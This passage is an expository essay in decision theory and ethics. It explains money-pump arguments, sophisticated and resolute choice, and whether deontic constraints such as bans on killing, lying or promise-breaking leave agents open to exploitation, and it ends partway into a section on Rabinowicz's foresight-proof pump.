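# Sophisticated choice, refusal to trade and resolute choice as defenses of constrained agents against money pumps

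## What is a money pump, and how can an agent choose over time?

A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, although it knew the whole sequence in advance. Decision theorists, who study what makes choices rational, count it against a pattern of preferences if the pattern would lead an otherwise sensible agent into such a sequence. The classic target is cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ethicists have since used the same style of argument to ask whether someone who refuses on principle to do certain things can be led into a similar sequence.

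In ethics, a deontic constraint forbids a kind of act, such as killing, even when doing it would prevent more acts of that kind or produce a better result. Some constraints lead people to start a course of action and then abandon it, at a loss they could have foreseen. An agent in that position can try to protect itself by predicting its own later choices, by declining offers, or by adopting a plan and sticking to it. Each defense is easiest to understand in the case of preferences, where the theory began.

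### The Standard Money Pump

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the oldest known example, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each switch. After three switches, the academic has his original contract again and is $60 poorer.

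A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A lottery ticket is a prospect, and so is a cup of coffee the agent is certain to get, which has only one possible result. A souring of a prospect X, written X−, is like X except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. The usual example is having a little less money, but an agent who does not care about money would need a different souring.

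Gustafsson's simplest circle involves coffee. A drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers three. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C, and write "≻" for "she strictly prefers". Then:

A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A

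Gustafsson also assumes that if an agent strictly prefers A to B, she prefers it by enough to make some small payment to get A instead of B. A with that payment deducted is a souring of A, written A−, with A ≻ A− ≻ B. Without this assumption, she could escape every pump by never being willing to pay for anything.

She starts with A, the one-lump cup, and gets up to three offers. Refusing any of them ends the sequence.

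| Offer | She holds | She can trade it for | If she refuses, she ends with | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | C | B | C | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | A− | B | she ends with A− |

She knows this whole table before the first offer arrives, and her preferences stay the same throughout. Her foreknowledge matters because a swindler who knows something his victim doesn't can take money from almost anyone, so losing to him is no sign of irrational preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, whose preferences over three types of computer run in a circle. He meets a series of trading opportunities he did not expect, and finishes with the type he started with and $97 of his original $100. Alex can fairly reply that he would have traded differently had he known what was coming, but the coffee drinker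 cannot, because she did know.

### Four ways of choosing

How she fares depends on how she makes decisions that stretch over time.

Under myopic choice, she treats each offer as if it were the only choice she would ever make. She prefers C to A, so she trades. She prefers B to C, so she trades again. She prefers A− to B, so she pays. She now has the cup she began with and less money.

A naive chooser looks further ahead. The drinker surveys every plan open to her, decides which endings are worth choosing, and acts in line with a plan that leads to one of them, without asking whether she will carry it out. But when preferences are cyclic, it is hard to say which endings are worth choosing. The ordinary rule permits an option if nothing else on offer is preferred to it, and here that rule permits nothing. Gustafsson therefore uses a more permissive one, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes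 an option only if some rival is preferred both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. If the drinker also prefers C to A−, as is plausible, then A− is preferred only to B. Since A is preferred to both A− and B, the rule excludes A− and permits A, B and C.

She may therefore plan to get B by accepting the first two trades and then stopping. After those trades, however, she can no longer keep A and must choose between B and A−. She prefers A−, so she trades again and pays, contrary to her plan. Theorists call an agent dynamically inconsistent when she will predictably depart from the plan her own standards now recommend. A naive drinker won't necessarily end up paying, since she might equally have planned to keep A and refused the first trade, but nothing in her method favors that plan.

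Under sophisticated choice, she predicts her own later choices and chooses now in the light of them. The technique is backward induction, which starts from the end:

1. At the last offer she would have B and could trade it for A−. She prefers A−, so she would accept.
2. At the middle offer, accepting B therefore really means ending with A−, while refusing means ending with C. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse.
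3. At the opening offer, accepting C therefore means ending with C, and refusing means ending with A. She prefers C, so she accepts.

She takes the three-lump cup, turns down the next trade and pays nothing. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen credits an article by Strotz with the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice, though much of that article concerns people who overvalue consumption in the near future. Foresight defeats the Standard Money Pump, but not every pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) is one attempt to build a pump that works against agents with foresight.

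A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even when she would abandon it if she considered the remaining options afresh. Suppose the drinker plans to stop at B. She accepts C, accepts B, and then refuses A−, although she would take A− over B in a fresh choice. If she plans to keep A, she refuses the first trade. Either way, she does not end up with A−. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and McClennen have argued that rationality sometimes requires sticking to a plan in this way. Gustafsson rejects each version of this view that he finds in the literature.

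### Why the past drops out

The dispute over resolute choice is about whether to accept Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

At the last offer, the drinker holds B and can reach only B or A−. No choice she makes now will change the fact that she once had A. Suppose a stranger with the same preferences has just sat down with a two-lump cup and gets the same offer. Separability requires the same verdict for both. If it is rational for the stranger to pay for the one-lump cup, it is rational for the drinker too, even though she gave that cup away two trades earlier. Backward induction relies on separability, which lets her work out what she would do at the last offer without asking how she got there or what she had promised herself on the way.

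In the forum thread *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, the original poster objects that separability amounts to giving agents no memory. The poster proposes that an agent instead look at the full decision tree, pick an ending in which it has not been pumped, and stick to the path that leads there, which is resolute choice. The complaint about memory is only half right, because an agent that satisfies separability may remember everything but may not treat the memory as a reason in itself. Gustafsson argues that by the last offer the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, and he sees no reason why the agent should care about it at that point.

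History can still matter if it changes what the outcome is. Gustafsson discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than just hand it over. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. This seems to violate separability, because a past event has changed which of the remaining options is rational. Gustafsson answers that Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different final outcomes, so the difference lies in what the mother can still bring about, and separability holds. He allows outcomes to be distinguished this way only where it is rational to care about the difference. Otherwise any odd sequence of choices could be excused by describing the outcomes finely enough. This limit matters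 for ethics because a deontic constraint often concerns what the agent has done, and it isn't obvious how much of that belongs in the description of an outcome.

### From preferences to constraints

Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, gives a simple case of a deontic constraint. Mac can stop Frank and Hank from each murdering a different innocent person, but only by murdering Jack, who is also innocent. Many people think Mac must not murder Jack, even though one murder is better than two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that on the familiar deontological views, each person is to obey the norm, and nobody has the task of maximising how often people in general obey it.

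Such a constraint forbids an act rather than ranking outcomes. Mac can agree that a world with two murders is worse than a world with one, and wish for the better world, while holding that he may not bring it about in this way. The Standard Money Pump, by contrast, depends entirely on rankings. The drinker makes each trade because she prefers what she gets. A theory built for preferences therefore needs further argument before it applies to Mac's constraint.

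Nair, adapting an argument from Campbell Brown, shows that a constraint against murder can't always be turned into a ranking of outcomes. The proposal is to rank outcomes in which Mac murders as worse, so that the prohibition follows from his trying to bring about the best outcome. But suppose that if Mary doesn't murder, John will, and if John doesn't, Mary will. The only two possible outcomes are that Mary murders or that John does. The constraint forbids both murders, but no single ranking of these outcomes yields both prohibitions. If it is better that Mary murders, an ethics of producing the best outcome obliges her to do it. If it is better that John does, it obliges him. If the outcomes are equally good, neither is obliged to refrain.

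The argument works against a ranking that everyone shares, but each person could still have a private ranking, in which Mary ranks the murders she commits last and John ranks his last. Private rankings would capture both prohibitions, but they would be of little help to anyone trying to money-pump a deontologist. The Standard Money Pump works only on circular preferences, and Mac's preferences need not be circular if he ranks every outcome in which he murders below every outcome in which he doesn't.

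Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, applies the theory of choice over time to deontic constraints, whereas Gustafsson's own pumps target preferences. Kowalczyk keeps the constraint as a rule about acts. He lays out a decision tree, works out what the agent's moral view requires at each point, follows the agent to the end, and compares the result with where another open course would have led. He compares them by the interests of the people affected, using a principle he calls Sequential Pareto, which forbids following a course that is certain to end as another available course would, except that someone is worse off. This is similar to the thought that one shouldn't pay for what one could have had for free, with a person's injury in place of a sum of money. A deontologist can accept the principle without first agreeing that good results justify forbidden acts, so a conflict between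 it and a constraint is awkward for the deontologist in a way that a complaint about lost good outcomes is not.

### Paying for nothing and missing a better course

Two things can go wrong for an agent choosing over time, and they are easy to confuse. An agent *pays for nothing* when it ends with a soured version of a result that another available course would have given it unsoured. The myopic drinker does this when she ends with A− instead of A. An agent *misses a better course* when it could have reached a result it likes more, and the result it got is not just a soured version of that one.

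The sophisticated drinker ends with C, although she prefers B and a path to B was open. She has lost no money. It would be harsh to blame her method, because her preferences are circular, so something she likes better was available whatever she ended with. Missing a better course can still be serious. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up one setting, can never permanently go back down, and can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. If he always takes the next step, he ends in excruciating pain with $10 million, and he would rather have stayed at 0. His ending is much worse than setting 0, but it isn't simply setting 0 with something taken away, because he got a fortune for his pain.

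An agent can end up worse off for no gain even without circular preferences. John Broome's example, which the encyclopedia also uses, is Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and may reasonably turn back at its foot. Each decision is defensible, but together they lead to a worse outcome than staying at home, because Isaac is no safer and the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son.

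Gustafsson defines a money pump more narrowly than this. Suppose the drinker starts with A and ends with C−, a soured three-lump cup, when she could have had C. She has paid for something she could have had for free, but not for something she could have kept for free, and she prefers C− to the cup she started with. Gustafsson does not think this is enough to show that her preferences are irrational. If it were, he argues, clearly rational preferences would also count as irrational in some cases with an infinite series of trades. Kowalczyk's principle, Sequential Pareto, is broader because it applies whether or not the agent started with the better result. An agent can therefore violate it without being money-pumped in Gustafsson's sense.

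If one counts murders, Mac does worse by refusing to murder Jack, since two people die instead of one. But he has not given something up for nothing, because he has avoided committing a murder, as his constraint requires. Commenters in the forum thread *What money pumps exist, if any, for deontologists?* make a similar point in terms of utility. One observes that a constraint which changes behaviour will lower utility without literally being a money pump, and another agrees about the loss but denies that it is an argument against constraints. A defender of constraints can openly accept Mac's loss as a consequence of the principle. A loss for nothing is much harder to accept, since the agent could have respected the constraint just as well without it.

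## Which deontic constraints leave an agent open to exploitation?

Mac's constraint rules out one kind of move. If it rules out the same moves regardless of how he came to face them, he is in the same position as someone who never had those moves, and having fewer options is not a mistake. A short derivation shows that this holds for any finite sequence of choices.

### Deleting the forbidden moves

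We assume an agent who knows the whole sequence in advance and can compare any two of its possible endings. Her ranking of them is transitive, meaning that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. We remove every move her constraint forbids, then solve what remains by backward induction.

Suppose Nora is selling a boat. She never lies, but otherwise she just wants the most money. A dealer offers her $3,000. She can accept it or turn it down and meet a private buyer, who will ask whether the hull has ever cracked, which it has. If she denies it, he will pay $4,000. If she won't answer, he will leave, and the dealer will then take the boat for $2,900. If she admits it, he will offer $3,200, and she could get him to pay $3,500 by inventing a rival bid.

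| Step | Permitted moves | Deleted move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept the dealer's $3,000, or meet the buyer | None |
| 2 | Admit the crack, or decline to answer and get $2,900 | Deny the crack and get $4,000 |
| 3 | Accept $3,200 | Invent a rival bid and get $3,500 |

At step 3, Nora has one move left and gets $3,200. At step 2, admitting the crack is therefore worth $3,200, more than $2,900. At step 1, meeting the buyer is worth $3,200, more than the dealer's $3,000. So she meets the buyer, tells him the truth and takes his offer. Lying would have made her $800 more, but no honest option would have made her more than $3,200.

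The same reasoning works for longer sequences. With one choice left, the agent takes the best permitted ending. Suppose she always reaches the best permitted ending when she has n choices left. With n + 1 choices left, each permitted move then leads her to the best permitted ending still available after it. She picks the move with the best of these endings, and because her ranking is transitive, no permitted course does better. She therefore never ends with X− when a permitted course would have given her X.

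Nora does have to predict that she will obey the constraint against lying. If the buyer would offer only $2,950 without a bluff, she should sell to the dealer. If she instead planned as though she would bluff, she would turn the dealer down in the hope of $3,500, find at step 3 that she won't lie, and lose $50.

When chance is involved, the derivation also needs Independence. Roughly, this assumption says that improving one branch of a lottery while leaving the others unchanged makes the whole lottery better for the agent. The best plan for the whole tree then also contains the best continuation in every branch she might reach. Gustafsson lists Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity as the four axioms that together yield expected utility theory for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. The derivation here doesn't use Continuity.

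A constraint must also leave at least one permitted move at every step, and some don't. *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (Hammerton 2020) describes Sylvia, who has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César, all due now. She can keep her promises to Asha and Beth, or her promise to César, but not all three. If her rule is simply that she must not break promises, it forbids both options, and deleting the forbidden options leaves her with nothing to choose.

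The agent can sometimes avoid this situation by looking ahead and ruling out moves that would inevitably leave her with no permissible option, such as making a promise that clashes with one she has already made. But an accident can make her promises clash after she has made them all in good faith, and then her theory needs more than a list of forbidden acts.

### Paying someone else to break the rule

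Suppose Mac won't kill Jack, but a contractor will do it for $20, and Frank and Hank will then spare their victims. Mac's constraint forbids him to kill but not to hire a killer, so he pays. Jack dies, as he would have if Mac had killed him, and Mac is $20 poorer.

Whether this is a money pump is disputed. Those who think it is, or that it is as bad as one, argue that an adversary can cheaply create situations in which Mac pays although the world turns out much the same. The constraint then lets others charge him whenever they create such a situation. Those who think it isn't a pump compare the contractor to a water-delivery firm. Someone with a rule against hauling water will pay for deliveries that other people don't need. He still gets water, and he prefers paying to going thirsty, so the firm has sold him a service.

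The definition of a money pump favors the second side, with a qualification. Mac could have gotten the same result for free only by killing Jack himself. If forbidden moves don't count as available, he had no free way. If they do count, the two results still differ in who killed Jack, and Mac cares about that. Someone who thinks it irrational to care who does the killing will say that Mac got nothing for his money, but that objection applies to the constraint itself, whether or not there is a fee. Mac is also consistent over time, since he can plan from the start to hire the contractor and will still want to when the moment comes.

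The case looks worse if the contractor arranged the threat himself, but that makes him an extortionist, and extortion works on anyone who cares about anything. A utilitarian, for example, will pay to stop someone from harming strangers. The constraint's distinctive effect is to remove a deterrent, because a robber who threatens to kill his victim for money runs less risk if everyone knows that the victim will never kill.

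One way for Mac to widen his constraint to cover hiring is to change whose killings it concerns. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) compares two versions. The agent-relative version requires each person to ensure that he himself doesn't kill, even to prevent more killings. The agent-neutral version, which Bruns takes from Tom Dougherty, requires each person to ensure that nobody kills to prevent more killings. Under this version, Mac may not pay the contractor and should stop him if he can.

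But the agent-neutral version can leave an agent with no permitted option. In Bruns's example, the Joker is using a trolley to kill five people. Bruce could stop it by pushing a heavy man onto the track. If he doesn't, Robin will certainly stop it by pushing two other people. Bruce can't ensure that nobody kills to prevent more killings, because either he or Robin will. Bruns thinks a believer in constraints should clearly want to say that Bruce must not push, and he looks for an agent-neutral justification that gives this answer.

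Mac could instead add a rule against paying for killings, but it is hard to say where that rule should stop. If it covers every payment that might lead to a killing, anyone can control Mac by threatening to kill in response to what he buys. If it covers only payments that look like hiring a killer, a broker with an opaque company can get around it. The derivation still applies to Mac wherever he draws the line, as long as the rule removes the same moves every time and leaves him at least one. Where he draws it affects how much he loses, and he may also gain from it. For example, a person who never says anything she doesn't believe may occasionally have to pay someone else to make a false statement for her, but people who know they can trust her will want to do business with her.

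### Permissions that run in a circle

The derivation also assumed that the agent could rank her permitted options, but she may be unable to if she follows ordinary moral judgments. The philosopher Frances Kamm, for example, has described cases in which an agent may do A rather than B, and B rather than C, but not A rather than C.

Suppose Ana has promised to meet a friend for lunch. She could also donate a kidney to a stranger who will otherwise die, which would mean missing lunch. Or she could go home, with both kidneys and without having lunch with anyone. Compare these options two at a time:

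- If the choice is between lunch and donating, she may donate, because saving a life justifies breaking a small promise.
- If the choice is between donating and going home, she may go home, because nobody has to give up a kidney.
- If the choice is between going home and lunch, she must go to lunch, because she promised.

Ana now faces the choices in sequence. She cancels lunch to donate, but at the hospital she changes her mind and goes home. Her friend is still at the restaurant and she owes him the lunch, so she takes a $20 taxi there. She ends up at the lunch she had originally planned, $20 poorer, and if each pairwise judgment is right, she did nothing wrong at any step.

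Nothing forced Ana into this, because she was permitted to donate and to withdraw but could have declined to do either. In *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality*, Willenken (2012) makes the stronger claim that very plausible moral principles generate sets of actions in which an agent has stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. He thinks almost anything recognizable as commonsense morality does this.

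If Ana's reasons have this form and she always follows the stronger one, she is in the coffee drinker's position, with lunch as A, going home as B and donating as C. If she chooses without looking ahead, she ends up paying $20 for the taxi. If she uses backward induction, she predicts that she would take the taxi from home, so leaving the hospital would mean a late and expensive lunch. She has stronger reason to donate than to do that, so she donates at the outset. This saves her the $20, but she loses a kidney even though she had stronger reason to go home than to donate.

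The cycle is also a problem for using private rankings to express Mary's and John's constraints, because a ranking can't be cyclic. Willenken concludes that consequentialists will struggle to reproduce commonsense morality by giving each agent her own ranking, and that we have to choose between commonsense morality and the plausible idea that reasons can't be cyclic.

Others doubt that the cycles are real. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) traces them to an unusual way of counting actions and argues that the apparent cycle disappears under traditional ways. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, blames incomplete descriptions of the cases. Ana's case shows how a missing detail could matter. Going home is wrong when she can still make it to lunch but may be fine when she can't, so "going home" seems to name two different options. Once the description includes the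 waiting friend and the taxi, it may be wrong for Ana to leave the hospital and simply go home. If so, there is no cycle, and she would be choosing between donating and getting to lunch late.

This reply is more than a convenient redescription, because it makes sense to care whether a promise can still be kept. But a defender of commonsense morality who uses it must find such a detail in every alleged cycle, including any new ones.

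### Breaking a rule once to avoid breaking it more often

Another difficulty arises when the violations that an agent could prevent are her own. Hammerton returns to Sylvia and changes the dates. The promise to César is now due today, and the promises to Asha and Beth are due next week. Because of an unforeseen complication, she can keep them only if she breaks her promise to César. Hammerton compares four rules, all of which forbid Sylvia to break a promise in order to stop other people from breaking theirs:

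| Rule | All three promises due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
| Never break a promise when you have the ability to keep it | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimize your own promise-breaking overall | Break César's | Break César's |
| Minimize your promise-breaking at this moment | Break César's | Keep César's |

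The "no verdict" entries depend on reading the rule so that Sylvia lacks the relevant ability when she can't keep all three promises together. Hammerton objects that the two non-minimizing rules give no advice where commonsense morality demands it, and concludes that constraints must be minimizing rules of some kind. The same four options exist for killing, where the choice is between killing one person now and killing several later.

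A person who always obeys the constraint against killing won't kill anybody later, so she has no later killings of her own to prevent. She can face a choice about whether to kill now to prevent them only if she expects to break the constraint or has already started something she can't stop. Hammerton gives an example of the second kind, in which someone sets up a computer program that will defraud a victim's account and can't be deactivated.

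Cote (2021) argues in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* that a person has a duty to violate a few rights now if she must do so to stop herself from later violating a larger number of rights that are at least as stringent. He derives this duty from widely accepted consistency requirements on choice. The duty covers only the agent's own violations, so someone who accepts it can still hold that a person may not violate rights to prevent violations by others.

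Sylvia's promises show how consistency could support such a duty. Suppose her promise to César is due tomorrow, and she follows the rule of minimizing promise-breaking at each moment. Nothing is due today, so the rule requires nothing of her yet. But it would plainly be wrong to ignore an easy way of preventing a breach tomorrow, and Hammerton points out that anyone who accepts this rule needs a second one about future breaches. If the second rule is to minimize them, Sylvia's best plan today is to break her promise to César and keep the other two. But tomorrow the original rule will require her to keep her promise to César. She can predict today that she will abandon the plan, so she is dynamically inconsistent.

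This can cost her money. Suppose the tasks for Asha and Beth require a van, which she must book today with a $20 deposit. If she is naive, she pays the deposit but keeps her promise to César tomorrow. She breaks the other two promises and loses the $20, although she could have broken them for free. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and might pay a friend $20 to take away the tools she needs for César's task, so that she can't keep that promise. She ends up having broken one promise and spent $20, although she could have broken it tomorrow without paying anyone.

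A rule that minimizes her total promise-breaking avoids this problem. Her past breaches are fixed, so the plan that minimizes the total today still minimizes the remaining breaches tomorrow. She breaks her promise to César and pays only for the van, which she uses.

Many deontologists won't accept that solution. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, agrees that it isn't enough to say that constraints concern each agent's own conduct, since this gives no guidance to someone who must kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. But she denies that the agent may kill the one, and holds that constraints are relative to the time as well as to the agent. Steuwer, in *Constraints You and Your Victims*, bases the constraint on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims, and argues that this explains why we may not violate rights to minimize our own rights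 violations.

The disagreement depends on what a constraint is for. Bruns describes one approach on which morality asks each person to have her "own moral house in order" before attending to other things. On that approach Cote's conclusion seems hard to resist, because one killing leaves her house in better order than five. The conclusion is easier to resist if the constraint protects the victim. Portmore sets out this view, which goes back to Robert Nozick and Kant, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, although he defends a rival. On this view, people have a dignity that nobody may trade away, even for more dignity, so an agent may not use a person as a means, even to reduce her own violations. The person she would kill today has the same complaint whether the five deaths she prevents would be her doing or someone else's.

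A deontologist of this second kind can also answer the charge of inconsistency. Sylvia ran into trouble because she planned, the day before, to break her promise to César as a means of keeping the other two, and her constraint forbade this when the time came. She can apply the constraint the day before as well and rule out the plan. Then she books no van, pays no friend, keeps her promise to César and breaks the other two. She breaks more promises than she had to, but she doesn't pay for anything she could have had for free.

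This answer depends on when a promise is broken. Hammerton suggests that the wrong in the fraud example happens when the person sets up the program, before any money moves. If Sylvia likewise wrongs Asha and Beth when she makes it impossible to help them, then she immediately breaks two promises by keeping her promise to César. Even the rule about the present moment would then favor breaking her promise to César. The deontologist has to say that Sylvia breaks the other two promises next week, or that what she brings about as a side effect matters less than what she uses as a means.

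So consistency alone doesn't establish a duty to minimize one's own violations, at least on this reconstruction. But it does rule out Sylvia planning to minimize them and then refusing to when the time comes.

### Giving the rule absolute priority

So far, it has been certain whether each act violates the constraint. In practice, almost anything a person does has some chance of killing someone. If Mac ruled out every option with such a chance, he might have none left. He could instead minimize the probability that he will ever kill anyone, and let his other preferences decide only when two options have exactly the same probability.

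Treating the constraint as a goal with absolute priority makes Mac easy to extort. Suppose a stranger tells him she has put a curse on him that will make him kill someone tomorrow, and offers to lift it for a fee. If Mac thinks there is any chance that this is true and that paying would reduce the risk, he will pay whatever he has. If he protects himself by assigning zero probability to his ever killing anyone, he ought to bet his house against a dollar that he never will. Defenders of constraints reply that hardly anybody holds a rule this strict, since ordinary people ignore tiny probabilities even if they don't say so when stating their principles. They add that a consequentialist who sets no upper limit on how bad an outcome can be is exploitable in the same way.

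Mac's preferences now violate Continuity. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, Continuity requires that they prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y if its chance of X is high enough, and prefer Y to some other such gamble if its chance of Z is high enough. Let X be Mac's present life, Y the same life with $1,000 less, and Z a life in which he kills someone. He prefers Y to every gamble between X and Z, even if the chance of Z is one in a trillion. An agent like this is sometimes called a lexi-pessimist, because avoiding the worst outcome takes priority over everything else, as a word's first letter does in alphabetical order.

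Continuity is different from the assumption that an agent who prefers A to B will pay some small amount to get A. Gustafsson notes that this assumption doesn't concern how preferences respond to changes in probability. Mac can satisfy it; his problem is that he will pay very large amounts for very small changes in probability.

Gustafsson finds money pumps he considers compelling against violations of Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. For Continuity he finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump, and it relies on the other three axioms. A simple case suggests why a full money pump is hard to find. Suppose Mac will keep his present life except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that he kills someone, and he pays $1,000 to remove that chance. He has paid for something he was virtually certain to have for free. An exploiter can make the chance as small as he likes and still collect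 the $1,000, but Mac always gets something for his money, because the remaining risk is removed.

How bad this result is depends on one's view of tiny risks. Someone who already believes that no finite sum is worth any risk of killing will not mind it. Most people will find it absurd, but they could do so without imagining an exploiter. The argument is therefore weaker than the money pump against circular preferences, in which the agent loses by her own standards.

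Mac is also consistent over time. Suppose a fair coin will send him down one of two paths. After heads he must choose between a 2% and a 3% risk of killing someone, and after tails between a 1% and a 5% risk. The safest plan is to take 2% after heads and 1% after tails, for a total risk of 1.5%. When the coin lands, he still wants to follow the plan, because the total risk is the average of the risks on the two paths, and taking the higher risk on either path would raise it. His other preferences settle any ties, and those are coherent. If he foresees the whole sequence, he will pay absurd prices for safety, but he won't pay for a result he could have had for free at exactly the same risk.

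### What makes a constraint inconsistent over time

A constraint therefore makes an agent dynamically inconsistent when its verdict on the same course of action changes over time, in a way she can predict and without any change in her aims. Its strictness is not the problem. The verdict of Sylvia's constraint changed when a promise fell due, and the verdict of a more moderate version of Mac's rule can change because a risk has passed.

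Suppose a ferry captain will not follow any plan that carries more than a 1% chance of killing a passenger. She could make one trip on Monday and another on Tuesday, each with a 0.9% chance of a death. Making both carries a chance of about 1.8%, so on Monday she may plan only one, and she picks Monday's because it pays better. If that trip goes well, only Tuesday's 0.9% risk remains, so her rule allows the second trip, and she will make it because she wants the money. She can predict this on Monday, so she might pay someone $20 to cancel Tuesday's sailing, although she could stay ashore on Tuesday for free.

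She could avoid this by counting Monday's risk against Tuesday's limit, but then two captains with the same options on Tuesday could face different requirements because of what happened on Monday, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. If she instead applies the limit to each trip separately, she makes both trips and is consistent, but she accepts a total risk that she would refuse if it came all at once.

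Portmore describes a limit that suits a captain better, because it ties the permitted risk to the good achieved. One may take a chance n of murdering someone only to save at least n × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. The limit forbids this, because a 0.5 chance requires saving 500 lives. If two separate acts each meet the limit, their combination does too, since the lives saved add up and the chance of at least one murder is no greater than the sum of the two chances. So an agent who takes such risks one at a time can't end up with a combined risk that she would have refused at the start.

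Even under this limit, what is permitted can change if the agent learns something between steps. While the wheel's result is unknown, Paola may accept a 0.5 chance of killing Aditya to save 500 lives. If she found out halfway through that he would be the one to die, and could still stop the wheel, she would need to save 1,000 to let it continue. Constraints that depend on who is known to be at risk have the same weakness. A constraint that never changes can still contribute to a cycle if the agent combines it with a principle that favors whatever is better for everyone.

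## Can an agent escape a money pump by foreseeing it?

An agent whose constraint has led her into a cycle may hope to escape a money pump by foreseeing it, as the coffee drinker escaped the Standard Money Pump. For a long time many theorists thought this would work. Rabinowicz calls this the modern view in *Money Pump with Foresight*, a 2000 chapter, and cites Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming may reject the offer. McClennen thought resolute choice was a better policy than sophisticated choice, but he too granted that sophisticated choosers escape the pump. Rabinowicz had also argued in 1995 that they do.

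A good argument supported this view. In the Standard Money Pump a refusal ends the sequence, so the drinker can be sure of keeping A by refusing the first trade. If she uses backward induction, she knows where accepting would lead, and she accepts only if she prefers that ending to A. So she either keeps A or ends with something she likes better, and she can't end with A−. The argument works for circles of any size and for any number of rounds, but only if she can stop the offers by refusing one.

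### Offers that come back

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on an agent who foresees it. The exploiter is persistent and has three rounds. If the drinker refuses an offer, he repeats it in the next round, and if she accepts, he offers the next trade in the circle. In Rabinowicz's version she pays a small fee for every trade. In Gustafsson's simpler version, used here, she pays only for the trade from B to A−.

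Since a refused offer comes back, it doesn't matter in which rounds she trades. Only the number of trades matters:

| Trades in three rounds | She ends with |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

She prefers each row to the one above it. Working backward:

1. In the last round, she accepts whatever he offers, because she prefers it to what she holds and no more offers will follow.
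2. In the middle round, she knows she will trade once more afterward. If she has already traded once, accepting now leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. If she hasn't traded yet, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so she accepts.
3. In the opening round, she knows she will trade in both later rounds. Accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts.

She makes all three trades and pays for the cup she began with, although she could have kept it by refusing three times. Rabinowicz proves by induction that the same happens with any number of rounds. However many rounds remain, accepting now leads to one more trade in total than refusing, and she always prefers the result of one more trade.

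Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still say which options are worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if she can't. A persistent exploiter can pump an agent with a benign cycle too, because he only lets her choose between two options at a time.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

To use backward induction, the drinker must predict what she would do at every point in the sequence, including points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. If backward induction is right, refusing the opening offer is irrational. So if she refuses it, she has evidence that she doesn't always choose rationally, and it isn't clear why she should expect to choose rationally after that. Ken Binmore and others raised this objection to backward induction in the 1980s.

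The objection affects the pump with repeated offers but not the backward-induction solution of the Standard Money Pump. In the standard pump, the only choice that can follow an irrational move is the last offer, where the agent has nothing left to predict. Rabinowicz thought an agent could explain away a few lapses as isolated mistakes if the sequence was short and she began with a firm belief in her own rationality. Many people may react that way, but rationality doesn't obviously require it.

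Gustafsson shows how an agent's doubt about her own future rationality can stop the pump. Suppose the drinker expects that if she accepts the opening trade, she will stubbornly refuse the other two and be left with C. If she refuses the opening trade, she expects to choose rationally afterward and end with B. She prefers B to C, so she should refuse. Her expectations are coherent because she predicts stubbornness only after accepting the opening trade, which would itself be irrational given those expectations. She therefore ends with B without paying anything.

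Tom Dougherty tried to avoid the problem with a pump that gives the agent no reason to predict anything. She starts with one unit each of A, B and C. She can trade an A for another C, a C for another B, and a B plus a small fee for another A. She prefers to make each trade whether or not she makes the others, but if she makes all three, she ends up with one unit of each again and less money. In the appendix to *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if her preferences for an extra unit don't depend on how many she already has. A second three-lump coffee, for example, is worth less than the first. They add that one choice may affect how rationally she makes the next, so she can't treat the trades as independent.

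### Paying at once

Their own solution, the Upfront Money Pump, reverses the order of the offers and ends the sequence when the agent accepts an offer rather than when it refuses one.

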